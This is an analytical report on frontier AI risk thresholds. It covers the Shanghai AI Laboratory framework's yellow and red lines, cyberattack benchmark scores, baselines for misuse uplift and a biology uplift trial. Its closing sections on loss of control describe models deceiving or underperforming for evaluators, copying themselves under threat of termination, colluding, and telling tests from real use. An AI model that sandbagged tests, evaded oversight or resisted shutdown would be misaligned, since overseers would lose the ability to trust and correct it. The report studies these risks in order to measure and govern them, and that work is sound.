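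There is also a political reason, since a coalition that includes both former presidents and OpenAI's chief scientist would probably have fallen apart over whether the limit should be 1% or 50%. Some of these choices aren't purely scientific. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that scientists can work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing trade secrets. But she says verification cannot take the politics out of some questions, including where to place red lines. For replication, this would mean that scientists mostly design the test network, while governments have to decide what chance of escape they could accept.

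Nobody can enforce an undefined red line. It fails Raman and colleagues' test, because evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model. A government could also sign an agreement against "autonomous replication" and then choose a definition that none of its companies' models met. The organisers say that red lines should be "clear and verifiable", but their examples do not yet meet that standard.

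The treaties they cite as precedents support the criticism. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. AI would also be harder to inspect than chemical weapons, because inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile.

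Experts who agree on which areas of risk matter may still take time to agree on specific red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that the same six areas came up independently at every workshop it covers: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, autonomous weapons, children's safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yet the 76 experts at one of those workshops did not reach full consensus on the candidate red lines. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* reports that a participant in a different set of discussions complained of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people share goals but can't agree which harms to put first. It also reports a warning that too much attention to frontier risks could hide harms that communities already face.

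Leaving the definitions open was reasonable for a campaign that needed to get governments talking, but it becomes harder to defend as the capabilities get closer. The Global Call's organisers cite a forecast that AI could gain the ability to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority. The Beijing scientists had wanted the tests to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines, but the tests for replication now look unlikely to be ready in time. Governments would do better to adopt provisional tests and revise them during the negotiations than to wait for an agreed definition.

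## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which pairs each red line with a yellow line that serves as an earlier warning. At the same time, the laboratory reported that none of the 18 leading AI models it had tested had crossed a red line.

Both organisations had called for such limits before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said international agreement was urgently needed on red lines, which he described as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". Concordia AI published the speech, in which he based his case on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it. He argued that nobody could predict how AI would develop and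 that progress might be exponential.

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, suggested yellow and red lines at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. He presented them as part of a "45-degree law", under which AI safety should improve in proportion to AI capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. The angle can only be a metaphor, since nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. SaferAI's pairing of risk indicators with control indicators is closer to a rule that a developer could follow.

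### How the framework analyses a risk

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that accompanied version 1.0, breaks each risk down into a deployment environment (where people will use the model), a threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and an enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do).

A hypothetical model that can break into company networks is unlikely to be used in an attack if it runs on an offline computer with three vetted users, because the environment is isolated and there is no threat source. If the developer publishes the weights, any criminal can become the threat source.

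The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also distinguishes the four risk domains by threat source. Misuse comes from a malicious outsider, and loss of control from the model's own tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

On the website, loss of control means that nobody controls an AI system any longer and people have no clear way to regain control. The loss can be active, when a system works against the people in charge, or passive, when people gradually stop overseeing it.

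The laboratory looks for seven dangers. These are the dangers behind the lines, with the results Chen and colleagues reported in July 2025:

| Area | The danger | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model gets from finding a weakness to a working attack by itself | Green for all models |
| Biological and chemical risks | It supplies hazardous knowledge or helps people correct faulty laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
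| Persuasion and manipulation | It shifts opinions substantially, especially by unfair influence | Yellow for most |
| Deception and scheming | It says what it does not believe, or underperforms on purpose in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research | It appears to share its developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | Green for all |
| Self-replication | It sets up a working copy on another machine without human supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
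| Collusion | Several AI agents work together to cheat people out of money or information | Green or yellow |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. All or nearly all of the seven items on the list concern misuse or active loss of control. None is clearly aimed at accidents or passive loss of control. A test of the model alone could hardly detect passive loss of control, because it depends on how much authority people hand over.

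### What each zone permits

A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer may release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the yellow and red lines is in the yellow zone, where the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model and how. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend "development and/or deployment".

The Seoul commitments seem to contain both a point where safeguards become compulsory and a point where a company must stop. The Shanghai framework clears up this ambiguity by setting a separate line for each. It also avoids the Berkeley researchers' problem of calling a model "intolerable" when they may only want its developer to manage it more carefully.

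However, the words "and/or" allow a developer to suspend deployment alone. That may be enough when the danger is misuse by customers, as long as nobody steals the model, but a model that tries to escape control could do so from inside the developer's own network. For the loss-of-control lines, a developer should have to suspend both development and deployment.

The biological result also shows that the zones by themselves do not settle who has to prove what. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and they wrote that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. Most of these models need stronger safeguards if the developer has to prove that its model is green, but not if it has to act only when someone proves that the model is yellow. The first rule seems better for weapons that could start an epidemic.

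### From a cyberattack to a score

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cyberattack scenarios. In one, a person attacks with the AI's help. In the other, the AI carries out the whole attack, from scouting the target to breaking in.

For the first scenario, the laboratory uses Cybench, the set of hacking exercises in SaferAI's fictional rule. An AI agent works through the exercises in a sealed-off computer environment. The models solved the easy and medium exercises quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Liu and colleagues treat the results as a measure of uplift, but no people take part, so the test cannot measure how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. The test measures the model's capability, which is a reasonable stand-in for uplift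 if the limits are clear.

For the second scenario, they use PACEbench, which has 32 test environments of increasing realism. In 17 of them, the agent faces one computer with one known weakness. Seven have several computers, and most of these seven environments mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, so the agent has to find the right target. In five, it has to break into one computer to reach the next. In the last three, the target is protected by a web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests. The agent gets five attempts at each challenge, and one success is enough.

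The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the four groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, that gives 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335. Here are six of the ten models with published scores:

| Model | One weakness | Several computers | Chained attack | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
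| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

No model completed the hardest chained attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first computer but failed to move on to the next. Secure machines also confused the agents, many of which wasted effort investigating them. Liu and colleagues conclude that success against a single target is a poor guide to what a model would do in a real network, a caution that also applies to Cybench scores.

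The firewall results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded in any of the three challenges, yet their table gives three models a score of 0.333. Their formula counts each challenge as 1 or 0, so that score means one success out of three. The scores for chained attacks do not fit the formula either, because five all-or-nothing challenges can only produce multiples of 0.2. The most likely explanation is that they gave partial credit without saying so. Whether any model got past the firewall matters because getting past a working defence would be a natural place to put a yellow line.

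Basing a threshold on the overall score would also be a mistake. A model that beat every firewall and failed everything else would score 0.2, well below Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it might be more dangerous. An average is fine for ranking models, but for a warning, a developer should set a separate limit for each group of challenges, so that low scores in one group cannot offset an alarmingly high score in another.

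In July 2025, the laboratory placed every model in the green zone for cyberattacks. Liu and colleagues report the newer scores without saying which zone they fall in, so readers cannot tell whether 0.335 is well within the green zone or close to the yellow line.

### What changed in version 1.5

Version 1.5 appeared in February 2026 and covers 13 models available by the end of January, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and six Chinese companies. Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks.

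The zones seem to have dropped out of use. Chen and colleagues centred their 2025 summary on them, but the new abstract and introduction assign none, and the project's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, contains no yellow or red lines. The later work has more detailed tests and more material on safeguards. But the zones connected test results to decisions, so a developer who reads only the new scores has no instructions for acting on them.

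Assigning zones would have made the new persuasion results easier to interpret. Most models were already in the yellow zone for persuasion in 2025. The web summary now gives success rates between 82.2% and 98.8%, but it counts any shift in the intended direction as a success, however small, so high rates don't necessarily mean large effects. The Berkeley researchers' distinction between a detectable effect and a substantial one would help here. The new experiments also measure how well AI models persuade other AI models, which is weak evidence of how well they persuade people.

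The proposed remedy has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train models to resist persuasion, which reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62%. This extra training could protect AI agents from manipulation by other agents, but it does not make a persuasive model less persuasive to a voter.

Other additions concern what happens to a model after testing. Liu and colleagues found that if 1% to 5% of the data used to train a model further was flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also studied agents that pick up unsafe habits as they store memories and build their own tools, and found that reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe.

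These findings are a problem for any scheme that assigns a model to a zone only once. A customer who retrains a green model on slightly bad data may produce a yellow one, and the developer may never find out. The laboratory's website recommends periodic retesting, but someone would have to retest the customer's version as well as the original.

For self-replication, version 1.5 adds a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. Earlier tests could show whether a model was able to copy itself when told to. The new scenario appears to give the model its own reason to copy itself, so it comes closer to testing whether the model would do so without being told to.

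Liu and colleagues also tested a way to strengthen computer systems against AI attackers. One AI agent attacks a system and writes a report, and another uses the report to repair the system. They repeat this over several rounds, and with the stronger models, the defence worked in about 90% of cases by the fifth round. In the framework's terms, this makes the deployment environment safer without changing the model's capability.

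### What the yellow line adds

With only a red line, a company gets no warning before it has to stop at once, possibly after spending a fortune on training, and it will be tempted to dispute the test. An earlier yellow line gives the company time to build safeguards and a smaller decision to make first. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the laboratory's previous paper on the subject, would require only basic testing below the yellow line and much stronger evidence of safety above it. The scientists at the Venice dialogue had proposed almost the same thing three months before.

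The time the company has between the yellow line and the red line depends on how far apart they are and how fast models improve. Leading models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to between 55% and 60% in eight months of 2025, or 4.4 to 5 points a month. If the yellow line were a score of 40% and the red line 60%, the company would have between four and five months at that pace. If strong security takes a year to build, the yellow line would have to be between 0% and 7%, and almost every capable model would be over it.

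Developers should therefore measure the gap in months of expected progress and recalculate it when the pace changes. They also have to test often enough. The laboratory's two reports came out seven months apart, which in this example is long enough for leading models to go from below the yellow line to beyond the red one.

Warnings can also become less effective. Most models were yellow for persuasion in July 2025, and the laboratory could not make other companies respond. If companies keep selling yellow models as before, people will learn to treat yellow as normal. Either the persuasion line was too low, and the laboratory should have raised it and explained why, or most of the industry needed tighter controls than it had.

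A more basic problem with open models is that the yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, which a developer can't ensure after publishing a model's weights. Seven of the 13 models in version 1.5 are open, and Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, showing that open models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. For these models, the yellow line is useful only before publication. Once the weights are public, a model in the yellow zone has in practice already crossed a red line. A developer planning to publish weights should probably treat a yellow-zone result as a reason not to publish them.

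Even with two lines, someone must still judge which score counts as a warning, how to combine several tests, and how much the deployment environment can offset a dangerous capability. The last judgement is the easiest to abuse, because a company could keep a risky model in the green zone by describing its customers as vetted and its servers as secure. An outsider who saw only the test scores could not contradict it.

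### Independence and uptake

Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models. At the 2025 conference, it presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that its developers say has learned to reflect on safety on its own. The 13 models evaluated in version 1.5 all came from other developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the laboratory is state-backed and a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

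These ties could influence where the laboratory draws a line or which models it picks, though the published scores show no obvious favouritism. American models came first and second on PACEbench, but the benchmark tests attacking ability, so a high score is not really favourable. The laboratory has released DeepSafe, a toolkit with the benchmarks behind its evaluations, so others can rerun the tests to check the scores, though not the choice of lines. The obvious next step would be for someone else to test the laboratory's models and publish the zones.

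The framework has had official encouragement in China. Concordia AI reported that Huo Fupeng, an official at a centre under the state planning commission, praised the 45-degree law at the 2025 conference as a leading domestic example of work on frontier safety. There is less evidence that companies use the framework. At the same event, an industry body and a government-affiliated think tank released updated voluntary safety commitments with 22 signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The signatories promise to test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the commitments do not define those risks.

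Chinese standards bodies have moved in a similar direction, though no documented link connects their work to the Shanghai lines. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in a new standards roadmap. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 3.0 of its own AI safety framework in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Tsinghua University's website describes the report by Chen and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but the entry doesn't name any of these institutions.

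Concordia AI has continued to measure risk through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what it called a "key threshold". That threshold may not be one of the framework's red lines, but these findings are a good reason not to rely on the green results of July 2025, or on tests that stopped with the models of January 2026.

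## The choice of baseline for measuring misuse uplift

A limit on misuse uplift has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the baseline. Suppose 40% of novices complete a harmful task with the help of a new AI model. These invented figures show how far the uplift depends on what the comparison group has:

| What the comparison group has | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
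| No tools at all | 2% | 38 points |
| The internet as it was in 2023 | 10% | 30 points |
| The internet today, with AI answers in search results | 18% | 22 points |
| An open-weight model already released | 30% | 10 points |
| Textbooks and an expert to ask | 35% | 5 points |
| The best rival model | 36% | 4 points |

The model exceeds UC Berkeley's 25-point limit only in the first two rows, so a company could pass by choosing any of the other four baselines and reporting its results honestly.

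The no-tools baseline is the easiest to reject, because attackers can use search engines and this baseline would count information already available in a public library as uplift from the model. The other baselines are all defensible for some purpose.

### What researchers and companies compare with

Much of the current thinking comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asks how much risk open-weight models add compared with a baseline such as web search or closed models. Kapoor and colleagues noticed that researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, a language model's ability to give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics seems alarming when considered alone, but less so when compared with the internet, where the same information is available.

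Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this does not make them wrong.

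Open models can add considerable risk even when an older tool does the same job. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images, but open models made this much easier for non-experts, who could now produce images of a specific person. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding security flaws, because hackers had long used automated software for this and defenders could use it too.

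The method requires analysts to state their baseline but leaves the choice to them. Raman and colleagues choose web search as the baseline for attackers with little training, because these attackers are relatively numerous and would otherwise use a search engine. For skilled attackers, they would add specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet. They accept other AI models as an extra comparison but never as the only one. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also leaves language models out of its baseline.

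Companies are less consistent about the baseline. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has separate thresholds for novel and known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, but it specifies no baseline.

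Other companies have compared their models with whatever is available at the time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, and some of these let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor moves first. Microsoft considered the uplift beyond other available tools, including current open-weight models. Amazon looked for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include AI models. Meta's critical threshold applied only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models from different companies would meet that threshold, because an attacker without access to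 one could use the other.

A baseline of "the internet" also needs a date, since search engines now answer many questions with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in an issue brief that fixing the baseline to a year such as 2023 prevents a "shifting goalpost". If the comparison group's resources improve every year, a model with the same abilities will appear to give less help each year.

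### How risk can grow without any model crossing the limit

Suppose the limit is 25 points and a developer compares each model with the one before. In this invented example, 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and each new model raises the figure by 10 points:

| | Share who succeed | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | | |
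| Model 1 | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 25% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Model 3 | 35% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Model 4 | 45% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Model 5 | 55% | 10 points | 50 points |

When the developer compares each model with its predecessor, none comes close to the limit. Compared with the internet alone, Model 3 is over the limit and Model 5 is at twice the limit. If one novice attempted an attack each century, the yearly probability of a successful attack would have risen from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 180.

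Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, while Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected across the industry. Competition can speed this up. If five companies each release one of these models and compare it with the best rival model, the whole rise could take a few months, and each company could truthfully say that it had added only 10 points.

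European transport regulators use a moving baseline without this problem. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues mention a principle that a new transport system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones. Because this rule allows no increase, risk can only stay level or fall as the baseline moves. A limit of 25 points, or even 5, allows an increase each time the baseline moves. A regulator could set the limit at zero, but no affordable trial could confirm that a new model adds no uplift.

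Including rivals' *future* models in the baseline would be even worse. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each company's release could then confirm what the others had predicted.

### When an equally capable model is already public

There is still a good argument for comparing a model with its rivals. Suppose the weights of Model 5 are already public, and another developer finishes a model with identical abilities. The new model is also 50 points above the internet, so a fixed baseline would rule it out. But withholding it would stop few attacks, if any, because attackers can download Model 5. The public would lose the new model's benefits and gain almost no safety.

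Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

This argument holds only if the models are equally accessible as well as equally capable. Suppose the existing model is closed, and its safeguards stop 80% of attackers. Only the remaining 20% get the 50 points of uplift, so the average uplift across all attackers is 10 points. If the second developer then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, every attacker gets the full 50 points. Comparing the two models' capabilities would not reveal this 40-point rise in average uplift.

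Even a second model with equally good safeguards can add risk. If the safeguards on each model independently stop 80% of attackers, someone who tries both has a 36% chance of getting past at least one, so the average uplift rises from 10 points to 18. Real safeguards probably share weaknesses, which would make the increase smaller.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues add that attackers might combine two models with slightly different strengths. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's model well enough to call it equal to its own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before determining whether the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds, even though it knew far more about that model than about any rival's. Public test scores may not be comparable, and companies keep some safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates its safeguards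 will conclude too easily that its own release makes no difference.

A closed model's developer can also withdraw or fix it, but withdrawing it achieves little if a second company has by then published the weights of an equivalent model. The argument for releasing a duplicate is therefore convincing only when the existing model has open weights and the new one is no more capable and no easier to misuse. Even then, Raman and colleagues would not accept the argument as a reason to publish weights, because every open release would be used to justify the next.

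Each developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is very large. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that marginal risk should not be an accepted policy concept because it justifies risks that nobody should take. The post claims that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply offers a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each adds only about 3 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total. The reply's arithmetic is right, but its example supports the post's main argument, since all three developers could describe their contribution as minor while disaster was almost certain.

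A fixed baseline without current AI should determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, because only a fixed baseline tracks the total uplift. A comparison with available models can then help determine how to respond. A regulator might reasonably impose lighter restrictions on a true duplicate of an open model, but the public record would still list its uplift as 50 points and show that society needed other defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the compatible recommendation that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

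### What the largest laboratory trial found

Active Site's trial of 153 novices is a good test of how a threshold would work. Its baseline, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a comparison group of 76 people who could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 people had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

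The core sequence of three tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, so the mid-2025 models were well within the 25-point limit on that measure. But the rule applies to every relevant stage of an attack, and the result for one of the individual tasks is less clear.

In that task, which was growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. These figures give an uplift of about 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 29. The estimate is within the 25-point limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the uplift was 17 points, with an interval from about 2 to 33. Growing cells is a routine laboratory skill, so a regulator might decide that it isn't a stage of an attack in its own right. If it does count, Raman and colleagues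 would want a larger trial. About 135 people in each group would bring the upper end below 25 points, provided the uplift stayed at 13.5.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

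Whether a 1.4-fold increase matters under the 25-point rule depends on the baseline success rate. With a baseline of 6.6%, the increase adds less than 3 points, and even the top of the interval adds only 11. With a baseline of 60%, a 1.4-fold increase adds about 25 points and reaches the limit.

The trial was much better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It still found signs of some benefit, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A regulator can conclude that these models did not add 25 percentage points to a novice's chance of completing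 the sequence in eight weeks, but not that they gave no help.

The researchers also gave everyone an equipped laboratory and separated the work into individual tasks, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. These can be serious obstacles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends using uplift to non-experts mainly as a reason for further assessment or safeguards, partly because an attacker with good information may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. (The Forum was one of the trial's two funders. Both had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.)

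### Why the result does not carry over to later models

Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors, and future systems may connect to software that automates laboratory work. People will also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although much laboratory work depends on judging what something looks like.

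The models changed even during the eight weeks. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The trial therefore compared access to a changing set of models from three companies with no AI. It could not measure how much any one model added to the others, which a company would need to know to compare itself with its rivals.

Written tests are faster, but in this case the models' high scores would have misled evaluators about how much the models helped novices. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for similar reasons in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure how much a model increases people's ability to do harm, whereas current evaluations rely heavily on fixed sets of questions. Studies with volunteers are hard to complete in time because developers release new models every few months. Developers could save time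 by giving testers access before release and by reusing the results of one internet-only group for several models, as long as the tasks and the type of volunteer stay the same.

Reusing those results would also keep the baseline fixed, which will become harder to do in new trials. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2023, and blocking AI tools does not remove web pages that people have written with AI since then. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but researchers running a trial in 2028 may struggle to find volunteers who are used to working without AI.

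### Different baselines for novices and experts

Results from novices are weak evidence of how much AI would help skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or may fail to notice when an answer is wrong, which could explain why trained researchers have had more success with AI. In the trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped volunteers grow cells. But nearly all the volunteers were close to beginners, so this comparison could not show how much AI would help an experienced virologist.

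A trial can understate a model's uplift to a skilled team by giving the comparison group too much help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-funded team has a 30% chance of developing a new weapon with textbooks and the internet, 70% if it also recruits a leading specialist, and 70% if it uses an AI model instead of the specialist. The model gives 40 percentage points of uplift over textbooks and the internet alone, but none over the specialist.

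A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons when it can replace the specialist. A trial with a specialist in the comparison group would therefore show zero uplift for a model that had just crossed the threshold. The comparison group should have only what a real attacker could get, and if there are only a few hundred such specialists in the world, most attackers could not recruit one.

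The same reasoning suggests using the internet without AI as the baseline for novices. A single trial cannot cover both novices and experts, so a threshold for weapons needs at least two baselines, each with its own type of attacker, permitted resources and date. A model that exceeds the limit for either group should count as over the threshold, because if a developer averaged the two results, little help for novices could offset dangerous help for experts.

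## Whether the thresholds should cover loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Uplift trials are little help with this risk because the threat comes from the model itself. Koessler and colleagues list loss of control among the severe risks of frontier AI but call it "more speculative" than misuse.

### Reasons to leave it out

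Analysts estimating the risk of a biological attack can at least start from the few attacks that have occurred. Applying the same formula from GovAI's 2024 method to loss of control requires estimating how many times models will try to escape human control and how likely they are to succeed. When GovAI published the method, there were no past events on which to base either estimate.

Researchers also disagree about how loss of control would happen. Some expect a capable model to resist shutdown and acquire resources because both would help with almost any goal. Others think such behaviour depends on training and that developers can avoid it. The two groups will build different risk models and get very different risk estimates.

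An error in the estimate could also apply to every copy of a model at once. A million copies of one model have the same training, so if one would try to escape in a certain situation, most of the others probably would too. Human attackers differ from each other, so misjudging one hardly changes the total risk estimate.

Most tests also measure what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do. A model that copies itself when told to might never do so unprompted. This gap matters less for misuse, because some people do want to build weapons.

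### Reasons to include it

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, studies loss of control because of its potential severity. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the worst case as catastrophic and irreversible, and says this warrants close attention despite the uncertainty. Irreversibility also affects when a limit has to apply, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to help criminals, but not a model running on computers outside the company's control.

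A model that misleads its testers undermines every other threshold. This is a better argument for covering loss of control than severity alone, which is a weak argument because people can imagine more disasters than a developer can set thresholds for. Suppose a model would give novices 30 percentage points of uplift on a weapons task but underperforms in the trial, so testers measure only 10. The result falls below Berkeley's 25-point limit, and the developer releases the model. Raman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model hides its knowledge of weapons during tests and later helps a terrorist cause a pandemic. They therefore treat deception of evaluators as a risk that cuts across all the others.

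This argument holds even for people who don't believe that AI might take over. A regulator who cares only about biological weapons still needs to know whether the biological tests can be trusted. That is a good enough reason for the thresholds to cover deception, though not necessarily the other parts of loss of control.

### Which proposals and companies cover it

All five proposals address loss of control in some way, but only some of them set a limit:

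| Proposal | How it covers loss of control |
|---|---|
| GovAI | Names it as a severe risk but sets no limit |
| UC Berkeley | Thresholds for autonomy and deception, with a provisional figure for one ability that deception requires |
| SaferAI | Wants positive evidence that very capable models won't cause serious harm, but gives no figure |
| Scientists and campaign groups | Red lines on self-copying, self-improvement, power seeking and deception |
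| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow and red lines for deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication |

Company frameworks mostly cover AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has thresholds for self-improvement but none for self-replication or deliberate underperformance in tests, which it treats as research topics. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has levels for models that accelerate AI research, plus an exploratory approach to models whose reasoning could help them undermine human control. Anthropic's policy has included thresholds for automated AI research since 2024.

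Companies may prefer research thresholds partly because they can observe their own research but have no comparable way to tell whether a model is deceiving them.

### Berkeley's limits on autonomy and deception

Two of Berkeley's intolerable-risk thresholds for autonomy matter most for loss of control. A model crosses the first if it can copy itself or get its own weights out of the developer's systems, and the second if it can carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks that would contribute to critical steps in improving models. The second threshold is low, because a model could cross it by doing one important piece of the work while people did the rest. Raman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model over this threshold could not necessarily keep improving, since it might lack the resources.

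The deception threshold covers any model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety, but Raman and colleagues had no reliable way to check for this. Researchers were experimenting with methods such as looking for inconsistent answers, or comparing a model's internal representation of a sentence with what it wrote, but none seemed mature enough for high-stakes decisions.

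They therefore looked for an ability that a model would need before it could strategically deceive evaluators. They chose evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

### The 60% rule

Raman and colleagues propose that a model poses an intolerable risk of deceiving its evaluators if it correctly distinguishes testing from real use at least 60% of the time. The rule exempts models with strong evidence of alignment, meaning that their goals are the ones their developers intended.

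A model that can't tell the difference will guess right about 50% of the time. Raman and colleagues reason that a model that is right 60% of the time has a "non-negligible" ability to underperform on purpose or otherwise mislead its testers. They want developers to test for this often during training and to stop scaling up the model if it reaches the limit.

The 50% starting point holds only if half of the examples are tests. If 90% were tests, a model that always answered "test" would be right 90% of the time without any ability.

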